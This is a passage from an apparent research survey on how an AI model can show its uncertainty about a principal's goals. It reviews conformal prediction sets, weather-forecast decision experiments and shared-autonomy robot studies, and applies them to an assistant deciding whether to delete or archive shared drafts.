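Here α is the error rate that the designer is willing to accept, so α = 0.1 means coverage of at least 90%. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard way to build such sets, called *conformal prediction*. It works even if the model's own probabilities are poorly calibrated. For the assistant it might go like this:

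1. The developer collects 99 past requests for which the right goal is known.
2. For each request, the developer scores the right goal as 1 minus the probability the assistant gave it, so a high score means that the assistant thought the right goal unlikely.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a threshold. The general rule is to take position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of requests.
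4. For a new request, the assistant lists every goal that scores no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.75, the assistant lists every goal to which it gives a probability of at least 0.25. If it gives deletion 0.7 and archiving 0.3, it lists both, but if it gives deletion 0.99, it lists only deletion. The length of the list therefore reflects the assistant's doubt, which it would not if the assistant always offered its top three guesses.

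The guarantee requires the past and new requests to be *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that if they were shuffled together, no one could tell which were new. Past requests from other customers, or from the same principal before she changed her habits, may not be exchangeable with the new ones.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over requests. Suppose that of every 100 people who send this request, 60 want the drafts deleted, 30 want them archived, and 10 want them moved to a private folder where colleagues can no longer edit them. A list that always contained just "delete" and "archive" would have 90% coverage but would never include what the last 10 people want.

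*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examines how this affects decisions by simulating an expert, who picks the right answer whenever it is on the list, and a guesser, who picks from the list at random. The expert's accuracy on a rare answer is therefore the share of cases in which the list includes it. A method that improved coverage of rare answers raised the expert's worst accuracies while only slightly lowering the best. The guesser does worse as the list grows. If the right answer is on the list, the guesser has a one-in-two chance of picking it from two options and a one-in-three chance from three. A principal who knows what she wants is like the expert and benefits from a longer list, whereas an engineer with no idea what the customer meant is more like the guesser.

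A goal that the assistant never thought of has a probability of zero and therefore the highest possible score, 1. If the assistant had failed to think of the person's actual goal in ten or more of the 99 past requests, the threshold would also be 1, and the assistant would have to list every goal that anyone could have. In practice, it could meet the guarantee only by adding an entry such as "something else".

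### Robots that ask when the list is too long

*Robots That Ask For Help*, a 2023 paper by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, presented KnowNo, a robot system that applies prediction sets to ambiguous instructions. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put a bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question, and the system adds the choice "an option not listed here". The system takes the probability that the model gives each option's letter and uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks the person for help if there are more.

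KnowNo uses the set mainly to decide when to ask. Its designers can choose a target success rate, which the robot will meet on average if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and people answer its requests for help correctly. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac had the model consult stored examples of careful reasoning about ambiguous tasks before it judged the options. This kept the statistical guarantee and reduced unnecessary questions.

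KnowNo's rule would work well for the drafts if deletion had a probability of 0.7 and archiving 0.3, because both goals would pass the threshold of 0.25 and the assistant would ask. At 0.8 and 0.2, only deletion would pass, and the assistant would delete the files without asking. With the payoffs used earlier, deleting would then be worth 0 on average, archiving 6.8 and asking 8. Like other fixed thresholds for asking, the rule ignores stakes, so the designer would have to require higher coverage for irreversible actions.

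### How people decide with prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial to test whether prediction sets help people. Online participants named objects photographed from awkward angles, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. One group had no help, a second always saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a conformal set, which was shorter when the model was more confident. The researchers calibrated both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

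People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on all three tasks. The sets did not always make them faster than people without help. Part of the benefit probably came from having fewer options to consider, since the conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 entries. The trial therefore doesn't show whether participants also took a long list as a sign of doubt.

The emotion task is the closest to judging what a principal wants, because participants had to infer a stranger's state of mind from a few words. The model's first choice was right 67% of the time, close to the assistant's 0.7, while the conformal sets contained the right answer 92% of the time. But participants could always see all ten emotions, including those the list left out, and they learned the correct answer after each decision. An engineer reading a list of possible goals cannot see every option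 and may never learn what the customer wanted. The trial shows that a well-made list can help people choose between known options, but it did not test whether they would think of an option the list left out.

Cresswell and colleagues also did not show participants how the model ranked the answers. If they had marked the top-ranked answer, participants might have focused on it, as television viewers in Florida focused on the black line.

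Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it remains unclear how useful prediction sets are for human decisions, because a coverage guarantee has no straightforward connection to people's goals or how they use a list. In the example of the drafts, an assistant with a threshold of 0.25 would show "delete or archive" whether it gave deletion a probability of 0.7 or 0.3. An engineer who had to choose without consulting the customer could not tell from the list which option was more likely.

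### Three displays of the shared folder

Suppose now that the principal wants the drafts in her private folder. The assistant gives 0.7 to deletion and 0.3 to archiving and has not thought of anything else. It could show its uncertainty in three ways:

| Display | What the assistant shows |
|---|---|
| List | "You may want me to delete the old drafts or move them to the archive." |
| Sample outcomes | Ten previews of the folder afterwards. In seven the drafts are gone for good. In three they are in the archive, where the whole team can still edit them. |
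| List with an open entry | "You may want me to delete the old drafts, move them to the archive, or do something else that I haven't thought of." |

Nobody appears to have compared these displays in an experiment, so what follows is reasoning from the studies above.

The plain list works for a principal who already knows that she wants a private folder. If she only has a vague feeling that the drafts shouldn't stay where they are, she may pick archiving because it is closer than deletion to what she wants. The engineer is likely to think the choice is between deletion and archiving, and to choose archiving because it is safer. Archiving saves the files but still lets colleagues edit them, which is what the principal wanted to prevent.

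The previews cannot include a goal that the assistant has not considered, however many it generates. They can also miss a goal that it has considered. If the assistant gave the private folder a probability of 5%, ten random previews would leave it out about 60% of the time. But previews can help by showing consequences. A principal who reads that "the whole team can still edit them" may realise that this is her objection to archiving, and suggest the private folder herself. The words "move them to the archive" are less likely to prompt that thought.

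Previews also carry the risk that Padilla and colleagues found with storm tracks. If the assistant is unsure which drafts count as old, one preview in ten might show it deleting a contract the principal cares about. She might focus on saving the contract and overlook what happens to everything else. The assistant could reduce this risk by summarising the previews, for example by stating how many include each file, but that would turn the display back into a list.

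The open entry at least keeps the list from looking complete. It gives the engineer a reason to hold off, since both listed actions may be wrong, and gives the principal a place to put her own answer. However, it doesn't indicate what the other goal might be, and people may learn to skip it if it ends every message. A figure such as "something else, 20%" would be harder to ignore, if the assistant had a basis for it. Otherwise, the assistant could include the entry only when a request fits none of the listed goals well.

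For the shared folder, a short list that states the consequence of each goal and ends with an open option combines most of these advantages: "delete them, which I couldn't undo; archive them, where the team could still edit them; or something else". A principal could reply without seeing any probabilities, but the engineer would also need to know how likely each goal was. Full previews would be more useful for requests that combine many small choices, such as reorganising the whole folder, because no short list could cover the possible results.

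## Numbers and the quality of decisions

Adding a number to each item in a list of possible goals is the most direct way to show an engineer how likely each one is. These numbers should be judged mainly by what people do after reading them, because someone can like a display, feel sure they understand it and even pass a test on it, yet still approve a deletion they should have stopped.

### What people prefer and what they understand

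Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, surveyed 1,058 Florida residents and later another 616. Each person saw either the usual hurricane cone or a prototype graphic that added the storm's chance of landfall in each region and how strong it might be. In the second survey, 34.2% of respondents always preferred percentages in weather forecasts, 55% preferred some mixture of percentages and words, and 10.8% always preferred words. Nearly 90% therefore wanted at least some percentages, but this result shows only their preferences.

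In the same survey, people who saw the familiar cone gave it the highest average rating for being understandable, 3.98 out of 5, but got an average of only 1.88 of four test questions right, the lowest score of any group. People who saw a short table of probabilities and a map without the cone gave an average rating of 3.88 and got 2.51 right. The test favoured the tables somewhat, because one question was about the strongest intensity people could reasonably expect at landfall, which the cone doesn't show. A longer table helped people who were comfortable with numbers, but those who weren't found it the hardest to understand. Nobody in either survey had to make a decision, such as whether to evacuate.

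Eicher and colleagues also summarise a 2022 "living" review by Ripberger and colleagues, updated as new research appears, which found strong evidence for adding a number to a verbal forecast. But in a 2011 experiment by Durbach and Stewart, which Eicher and colleagues also cite, full probability distributions overloaded people and led to poor decisions, while a few selected points from them worked better.

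### Separating good decisions from good luck

Experiments on decisions usually give people the same kind of choice many times, with known payoffs. They can pay a cost C for protection, or go without and risk a loss L that will occur with probability p. Protection is the better choice on average when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) had 51 students run an imaginary road maintenance company through three games of 30 nights each. Salting the roads cost 1,000 tokens a night. If a student didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, the company paid a penalty that ranged from 2,000 tokens on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 50% on a Saturday, or above 10% on a Wednesday.

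Every student saw a temperature forecast. One group knew only that forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. A second group saw the likely error for each night, and a third saw both that error and the chance of freezing.

| What students saw | Average expected profit per game | Average actual profit per game |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 14,180 | 14,530 |
| Temperature and nightly error | 15,590 | 14,530 |
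| Temperature, nightly error and chance of freezing | 15,840 | 14,690 |

The extra information made almost no difference to students' actual profit, but actual profit depends partly on luck. A student who skips salting on a dangerous night and happens to get mild weather makes money from a bad decision. Expected profit is a choice's average result over all the temperatures that could have followed. Students who saw the nightly error had significantly higher expected profit and took less risk. Adding the chance of freezing brought no significant further gain, though a small one could easily go undetected in groups of 15 to 19 people.

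The same distinction applies to an engineer who approves deletion when there is a 70% chance the customer wants it. The customer will usually be satisfied, so a developer who only counted complaints could mistake a bad policy for a good one. With the payoffs used earlier, the engineer loses 5 on average by deleting and gains 7.2 by archiving.

Roulston and colleagues also worked out how often the extra information could matter by comparing the best possible strategy with a simple rule of salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing. The two strategies differed on six nights in the first game, two in the second and three in the third. On the other nights, a student could ignore the uncertainty without losing anything.

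### Numbers compared with advice

An assistant could withhold the probability and just recommend an action. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), tested this with another version of the salting game. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty was $6,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. The 304 students each made 120 decisions and earned real money if they did well. One group saw only a temperature. Two others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a recommendation from a computer aid that always applied the 17% rule.

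LeClerc scored each student by how far the expected value of their choices fell short of the best policy. These are the averages for students who started with the more accurate forecasts:

| What students saw | Average shortfall per night | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
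| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

Both groups given numbers did significantly better than the group given only a temperature. The group that saw days out of 100 also narrowly beat the group given advice. Eicher and colleagues cite a 2012 paper on road salting in which Joslyn and LeClerc also found that people made better decisions and had more trust when forecasts included their uncertainty.

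Advice helped surprisingly little, given that anyone who followed it would have played perfectly. On average, students abandoned it after only three nights. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the calculation behind the advice to some students and its long-run benefits to others, but neither explanation significantly improved trust or the overall value of their decisions. LeClerc suggests that people have different tolerances for risk and don't want someone else's threshold. An engineer might react the same way to an assistant that says only "I recommend archiving".

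In the third experiment, students given both advice and numbers did better than students given only a temperature, but no group received numbers alone. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference abstract on the same line of research, reports that adding advice to the numbers brought no further improvement.

Numbers also had drawbacks. When the less accurate forecasts came first, all four groups performed about equally, and the students kept making worse decisions after the forecasts improved. If the same happens with AI assistants, an assistant that misjudges its principal in the first weeks may gain little by showing good probabilities later.

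Students with numbers also did worse than the others when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%. Salting was the right choice on those nights, although the roads would probably not freeze. Students who saw "20%" salted less often, presumably because 20% seemed low. When LeClerc asked about strategy, only two of the 155 students with numbers mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. The few who gave a threshold put it at about 31%, or 27 days out of 100, on average. In *Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts*, tables and bar graphs of probabilities also helped students on average but led to worse decisions in some cases.

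Someone could make the same mistake with the shared folder, because a 90% chance that the customer wants deletion sounds high. With these payoffs, the remaining 10% is far too large a risk to take with files that nobody can recover.

### False alarms and trust

If a mistake would be much worse than a precaution, a good warning system will produce many false alarms. The same is true of an assistant that asks before deleting. Even if there is a 90% chance that the principal wants the deletion, asking is worthwhile, but she will reply "yes, of course" nine times out of ten. She may start to find the questions annoying and stop reading them.

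LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested two remedies for this problem: issuing fewer warnings and attaching a probability to each one. In this version of the game, detailed in LeClerc's thesis, the penalty was $5,000, so salting was worth the money once the chance of freezing reached 20%. The computer aid recommended salting at a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Even with the correct threshold of 20%, 29 of its 45 recommendations were false alarms.

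Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But when the correct advice included the chance of freezing, students followed it more, and the average expected cost of their decisions fell from $1,050 to $991 a night, where the lowest possible was $920. Their trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. An assistant might similarly write, "You probably want these deleted, but there's about a 10% chance that you don't, and I couldn't undo it." The principal can then see why it was reasonable to ask, even if her answer is yes.

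The trust ratings also give a reason not to treat trust as the goal. Students trusted the aid that advised salting only at a 40% chance of freezing about as much as any other. Yet following its advice had an expected cost of $1,138 a night, compared with $1,000 for salting every night. The aid rarely raised a false alarm, which may have made it seem reliable, but it also failed to warn on many nights when salting was the right choice. An assistant that seldom asks questions could earn trust in the same way.

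The salting experiments suggest that an assistant can admit uncertainty without losing trust, as does other work that Eicher and colleagues cite. Halvey's 2020 review of research on climate change and COVID-19 concluded that putting numbers on uncertainty either maintains or increases trust in the source. Rosen and colleagues (2021) found that people considered hurricane messages less reliable when they contained only words. But most people know that weather is hard to predict. A principal who thinks her request was clear may be less forgiving of an assistant that says it is only 70% sure what she meant, and none of these studies tested that.

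### Counting dots

A single percentage can't show uncertainty about a quantity, such as when a bus will arrive. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When(ish) is My Bus?*, designed the *quantile dot plot* for this purpose. It divides the forecast into equally likely outcomes and shows each as a dot, with dots stacked where outcomes are close together. In a plot with 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance. In Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a demonstration from a charting tool, someone willing to miss the bus two times in 20 counts two dots from the left and arrives at the stop by the time shown there.

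Kay and colleagues found that the variance in people's probability estimates was about 1.15 times lower with dot plots than with smooth curves. This modest improvement concerns only how people read the plot. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* that earlier tests of such displays for buses and trains had not measured the quality of decisions, so they had people decide when to catch a bus and rewarded them for choosing well.

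Dot plots made people's decisions more consistent. The standard deviation of each person's results was 3 percentage points, 4 points lower than in the control group. Cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus will have come by a given time, worked nearly as well. Both worked better than text, and how well text worked depended on which probability interval it gave. This is probably because a sentence about a single interval suits only people who want to take roughly that much risk, whereas a plot lets each reader choose how much risk to take. Fernandes and colleagues discuss whether the findings might extend beyond transport.

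For the shared folder, a dot plot could show the assistant's uncertainty about how old a draft must be before the principal considers it "old". If that uncertainty follows a bell curve with the figures used earlier (12 months, with a two-thirds chance of 6 to 18), two of 20 dots would lie beyond about 20 months. An engineer willing to accept a 10% chance of removing drafts she still considers current could therefore limit the clean-up to drafts older than 20 months. The plot would help much less with the choice between deleting and archiving, because fourteen dots for one option and six for the other give the same information as "70%".

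### Which misreadings change the decision

The payoffs from the shared-folder example show how accurately an overseer has to read a number. If p is the probability that the principal meant deletion, then on average

- deleting is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40;
- archiving is worth 6p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 4p;
- asking is worth 8.

Archiving is better than asking when 10 − 4p is more than 8, or when p is below 0.5. Deleting is better than asking when 50p − 40 is more than 8, or when p is above 0.96. Asking is best when p is between 0.5 and 0.96. If nobody is available to answer, the earlier break-even point of about 0.93 between archiving and deleting applies.

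An overseer who misreads the probability loses something only if the mistake leads to a different choice:

| True probability of deletion | What the overseer reads | What the overseer does | Expected loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | Asks | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | Asks | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | Archives | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | Asks | 0.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | Asks | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | Deletes | 3 |
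| 0.70 | 0.98 | Deletes | 13 |

The size of a misreading matters less than whether it changes the action taken, and between which actions. Reading 0.70 as 0.90 is an error of 20 points but does no harm, because asking is still the best action. Reading 0.90 as 0.98 is an error of eight points, but it leads to deleting instead of asking, for a loss of 3. Choosing wrongly between archiving and asking loses only 0.04 for every percentage point between the true probability and 0.5. Choosing wrongly between asking and deleting loses 0.5 for every point between the true probability and 0.96, more than twelve times as much.

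A rough display of confidence is good enough for most of the probability range. "Deletion seems more likely, but I'm far from certain" would lead an engineer to the right choice whether the probability is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Near the top of the range, the display has to distinguish 0.95 from 0.97. A plot with 20 dots can't do this, because 19 dots mean 95% and 20 look like certainty. A percentage can show the difference, if the assistant's estimate is accurate enough to justify it.

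When the estimate is not that good, the payoffs suggest a simple policy of always asking when deletion seems more likely than not. If p really is above 0.5, an overseer who follows this policy never loses more than 2 compared with the best choice, while one who deletes when p is actually 0.7 loses 13. A developer can therefore show a number that isn't very precise, as long as overseers don't take a doubtful 90% as permission to delete.

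### When a number looks more exact than it is

"97%" looks like a measurement, even if a model produced it in the same way as any other text. To check it, a developer would need around 400 past requests on which the assistant had stated 97%, and would need to know what the principal really wanted each time. Even then, the estimate of the true success rate would only be accurate to within about two percentage points. Few principals will ever make that many comparable requests.

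A study of AI advice suggests that numbers can also exaggerate small differences. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to answer customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies by how well they matched each email, so participants were in much the same position as an engineer trying to work out what a customer wants. Half saw the AI's confidence as decimals and half as traffic lights.

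The two formats produced similar results on most emails. On one email, the right reply was ranked second, and the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43 and both had a yellow light. People chose correctly more often with lights (45 of 51) than with decimals (35 of 53). Markus and colleagues suggest that the matching lights left the choice to the reader, whereas decimals always show one reply scoring higher. On another email, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, and the first had a yellow light and the second a red one. People did better with decimals (51 of 53 correct) than with lights (43 of 51), perhaps because the red light put them off the right answer.

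These results show that a display can create a distinction or hide one. They don't show which format is better in general, because each rests on one email and the emails may have differed in difficulty. Traffic lights for the shared folder would need to change colour at 0.5 and 0.96, and these points would move whenever the payoffs changed.

An assistant could instead state a range, such as "55% to 90%". Students in Roulston and colleagues' study made good use of a range around a temperature, although a range around a probability may be harder to understand. For the drafts, 55% to 90% lies entirely between the break-even points, so an engineer who trusts the range knows to ask. A range from 90% to 99% includes the upper break-even point, but asking is still safer because it would lose at most 1.5, while deleting could lose 3. A range therefore shows how weak the estimate is and need not make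 the decision harder.

### When a number leaves out the stakes

A probability doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. If the company had a backup and a wrong deletion scored −2 instead of −40, deleting would be better than asking at probabilities above about 0.83. If the drafts included the only copy of a contract and a wrong deletion scored −90, the break-even probability would be 0.98. An engineer who sees only "90%" can't tell which case applies, but should delete only in the first.

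The burden of asking can also vary. If it were 3 instead of 2, archiving without asking would be best up to 0.75, and deleting would be best above 0.94.

The assistant could calculate the break-even point and include it in the message: "I'm about 90% sure the customer wants these deleted. Because I couldn't undo it, I'd want to be at least 96% sure before going ahead." This gives the engineer the comparison that almost none of LeClerc's students reported making. But the 96% threshold depends on the assistant's uncertain estimate of how much the customer would mind losing the files. If the engineer knows about a backup and the assistant doesn't, stating the reason ("I couldn't undo it") makes the mistake easier to spot than giving the 96% alone.

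### When the reader already knows the answer

A principal who wants her drafts archived doesn't need an estimate of what she wants. She has to decide whether it is worth her time to check what the assistant is about to do. Suppose she receives the notification "Folder clean-up ready, 90% confident, starting at five o'clock". If q is the probability that the plan matches her wish, checking is worthwhile when

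(1 − q) × loss from a wrong plan > cost of checking

If the plan is to delete the drafts and she doesn't want that, she ends up with −40 instead of 10, a loss of 50. With q at 0.9, the expected loss is 5, which is more than the 2 she loses by checking, so she should check. If the plan is to archive them and she wanted them deleted, she ends up with 6 instead of 10. The expected loss is then 0.4, so she should ignore the notification. The two cases call for opposite responses to "90% confident", but she can't tell from the notification which plan it refers to.

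The 90% may also be wrong for her, because a figure that is calibrated across many people can still be too high or too low for one of them. A principal who knows that she keeps everything, unlike most people, should check even when the figure is high.

The notification would help her more if it described the plan, for example "Permanently deleting 40 old drafts at five o'clock." She could read this in a few seconds. If the effort of reading it counts as 0.1 instead of 2, it is worth reading whenever the chance of a wrong deletion is above 0.1 / 50, or one in 500. Once she has read it, she knows whether the plan is right, and the percentage adds almost nothing.

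An experiment on image recognition is loosely comparable, because the participants could look at the pictures and judge for themselves. In *Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2020) asked 286 people to identify what was in 24 images. People gave the exact label 25% of the time without help and 49% of the time with five ranked suggestions from an AI. Adding a confidence bar to each suggestion raised this only to 50%, and the bars made no significant difference with a single suggestion either.

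Numbers are more useful to a principal when checking takes a long time. Suppose the assistant has sorted 200 drafts into those to delete and those to keep. Reading the whole list would take her 10 units of effort, and wrongly deleting an important draft would be a loss equivalent to 50. Checking the list is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a mistake is above 20%. If the assistant instead gives a separate confidence figure for each draft, and nearly all the risk comes from ten doubtful ones, she can check only those. That would take about 0.5 units, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of a mistake were above 1%. If she tended to overlook half of the mistakes, the threshold would rise to 2%.

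## Experiments in which a robot shows what it thinks a person wants

A principal who knows what she wants can correct an assistant's guess as soon as she sees it. Roboticists have studied this situation directly, mostly in experiments where a person steers a robot arm while the robot infers which object the person wants. The robot shows the person its probabilities for what she wants, so the results bear on preference uncertainty without extrapolating from research on weather forecasts. However, the groups are small, and reaching for a cup is a much simpler goal than most of the ones people bring to an assistant.

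### Sharing control of a robot arm

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a robot steer the same machine at the same time. The usual purpose is to help people with motor impairments, who may find it tiring to guide an arm with a joystick. At each moment the arm follows a blend of two commands:

movement = (1 − α) · person's command + α · robot's command

The robot's share of control is α. The robot has a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one from the person's joystick movements. For example, a push towards the cup raises the probability that the cup is the goal.

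The person normally can't see these probabilities. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user steering a robot toward a tissue that lies in almost the same direction as a cup. The robot's motion looks the same whichever object it has settled on, so the user keeps steering even when the robot has correctly settled on the tissue. If it has settled on the cup, the user finds out late.

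A robot has to track its uncertainty about what a person wants before it can show it. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, pointed out that robots learning from people's corrections stored only a single best estimate of what the person preferred. In their example, a user pushes a coffee-carrying robot away from a laptop. A table is nearby, so the robot learns to avoid both. A robot that also tracks its uncertainty would be confident about avoiding the laptop but unsure about avoiding the table, which the user may not mind. In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, the robot used its uncertainty to seek out more informative corrections. Later experiments showed users the robot's uncertainty.

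### Goal, path or full belief

In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people use a robot to pick up objects while wearing a headset that overlaid images on the room. One group saw no overlay. A second saw a sphere around an object once the robot estimated a probability above 50% that the person wanted it. A third saw the sphere and the robot's planned path. Brooks and Szafir measured how much of each movement people left to the robot.

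People kept their hands off the controls for 33% of the movement without an overlay, 39% with the sphere, and 58% with both the sphere and the path. Only the 58% was significantly higher than the 33%. People who saw the path also found the robot more predictable, while the sphere alone made almost no difference. This is probably because an arm sometimes has to move away from an object before grasping it, which looks like a mistake to someone who knows only the goal. A principal who sees "goal: archive the drafts" might likewise stop the assistant when it starts copying files to an unfamiliar drive.

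A newer experiment found that showing the goal was enough for a different purpose, improving the robot's guesses about which object the person wanted. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people try the same robot with no display and with four kinds of display. A screen or a voice identified either the likeliest object alone or several candidates with their percentages. All four displays significantly increased the share of time the robot's top guess was right and reduced how often it changed. The displays did not differ significantly from one another.

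Belsare and colleagues had not changed the software that made the guesses, so the improvement must have come from the people, who steered in a way that made their goal clearer once they could see the guess. Showing people a guess can therefore improve it. This may also explain why Brooks and Szafir got a different result. Someone who knows which object the robot has picked knows which way to push, but may want to see the path before letting go. Brooks and Szafir also had only nine people in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the sphere.

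People's preferences depended on the task. When shelving groceries, 52% liked the screen with all the percentages best, and 24% liked the screen with only the top guess best. When sorting recycling on a cluttered table, 16% preferred all the percentages and 48% preferred only the top guess. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Fewer people preferred the percentages for sorting, even though it was the more ambiguous task and the percentages were probably more informative there.

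For the shared folder, this is only weak evidence against showing the full belief. A robot that heads for the wrong bottle can turn round, so it hardly matters whether its top guess has a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. But that difference determines whether an assistant should go ahead with deleting files.

Liu and colleagues dispensed with screens and had the robot show its guess by how it moved. At each moment their robot scores a possible movement a by

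λ · [ log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most confusable other goal) ] − distance left to the inferred goal

The bracketed term is large when a person heading for the inferred goal would be much more likely to make the same movement than a person heading for the rival goal. The robot takes the direct route when λ is zero, but with a larger λ it exaggerates its path, swinging wide of the cup to show that it is going for the tissue.

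In a simulation with two nearby targets, Liu and colleagues stopped the movement halfway and asked 20 people which target the robot had inferred. People answered correctly 54% of the time when the robot took the direct route, barely better than guessing, and 96% and 99% of the time when it exaggerated its motion at two different levels. With a real arm and 15 people, exaggeration reduced the effort people put into steering by 27% but lengthened the average movement from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Some participants in the simulation found the stronger exaggeration pushy. The motion shows only which goal the robot rates most likely. Liu and colleagues meant the robot to signal its confidence by taking more or less control, but they did not ask participants how confident the robot seemed.

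### A display that waits and an alert that interrupts

All these displays depend on someone looking at them. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) studied people who also had another task to do. They call a display passive if it gives information to people who look at it, and active if it alerts people who aren't looking.

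Their passive display used the same kind of headset. It drew a path to each goal the robot was considering, with colour and transparency set by the probability the robot gave that goal. A path was invisible when the probability was near zero and turned from dull grey to bright orange as it rose, so someone watching could see the alternatives as well as the most likely goal. The active display was a wristband that squeezed the wearer's wrist and then vibrated in a pattern, such as top and bottom in turn, to suggest the direction of push that would give the robot the most information.

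The wristband should not go off whenever the robot is unsure. A robot carrying a cup towards some shelves may have no idea which shelf the person wants, but at first it doesn't matter, because the route is the same. Mullen and colleagues measure how much the doubt matters with

C = Σ b(g) · [ value of the best action for goal g − value for goal g of the action the robot is about to take ]

where b(g) is the robot's belief in goal g and the sum runs over all the goals. C is the loss the robot should expect from acting now instead of first learning the goal. When C exceeds a set threshold, the robot is in a *critical state* and alerts the person.

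The formula also applies to the old drafts, where the assistant believes with probability 0.7 that the principal wants deletion. Listing the drafts serves both goals equally well, so C is 0 and the assistant can go ahead. Archiving falls 4 short of the best action if she wanted deletion, so C is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Deleting falls 50 short if she wanted an archive, so C is 0.3 × 50 = 15. If the threshold is 2, the number of points deducted earlier for taking up the principal's time, the assistant would list the files and then alert her before archiving or deleting them. This agrees with the earlier comparison of payoffs, because the right action always scores 10, so acting is worth 10 − C and asking is worth 10 − 2. As with any list of goals, though, a goal the assistant has overlooked can't trigger an alert.

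Ten people tested the system by teaching a robot arm four tasks, such as where to put a cup or how to get around an obstacle. While teaching, they played a game on a screen, and they couldn't watch the screen and the robot at the same time. Halfway through one task, the robot abruptly lost what it had learned and they had to teach it again. Each person used four kinds of feedback: the headset, the wristband, both together, and a window on the game screen that showed the robot's belief and printed a text alert in critical states.

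Overall, steering time with the headset did not differ significantly from the time with the screen or the wristband, although Mullen and colleagues had expected the headset to minimise it by letting people see when the robot had understood. People scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband, evidently because they could stop watching the robot until it needed them. When they had both the wristband to alert them to look and the headset to show them when they had taught enough, they also spent less time steering than with any of the alternatives, and taught more efficiently.

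The two gains from the combination overlap, because Mullen and colleagues calculated efficiency by dividing the robot's final belief in the right goal by steering time. Several people found the headset uncomfortable, which may have worsened its results. Since the screen did about as well as the headset, Mullen and colleagues suggest that a screen with a wristband might do as well as their full system, though they did not test that pairing. The most important result for an assistant is that a text alert on the screen people were already watching did not free their attention as the squeeze did. A line in an activity log would presumably do even worse, because the principal has to open the log to see it.

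### How a visible belief changes what people's actions mean

People respond to the robot's belief when they can see it, and this changes what the robot should conclude from their behaviour. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) showed people the probability the robot assigned to each goal, as a percentage. Twenty-five people online watched an animated arm start to move and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. Ten people in a laboratory steered a real arm to a green cube. Both groups gave less input when they could see the percentages.

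From this the researchers reason as follows:

1. Without a display, a person has no reliable way to know whether the robot has understood, so they keep steering even if it has. Steering is then weak evidence that the robot is wrong.
2. With a display, a person who sees the right goal in the lead can save effort by letting go, and a person who sees the wrong one has a reason to push.
3. A push therefore casts more doubt on the displayed guess than it would have done without a display, and letting go supports the guess.
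4. A robot that interprets people as it did before it had a display will miss this evidence.

Hoegerman and colleagues changed the robot's model of the person to match. The robot assumes that people tend to choose inputs with a low cost. Without a display, the cost of an input for someone with a given goal is

cost = change in distance to the goal + size of the input

and with a display it is

cost = change in distance to the goal + b(goal) · size of the input

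where b(goal) is the displayed probability of that goal. Effort now counts heavily for someone whose goal the robot already favours, since they could have let the robot do the work. It counts for little if the robot thinks their goal unlikely.

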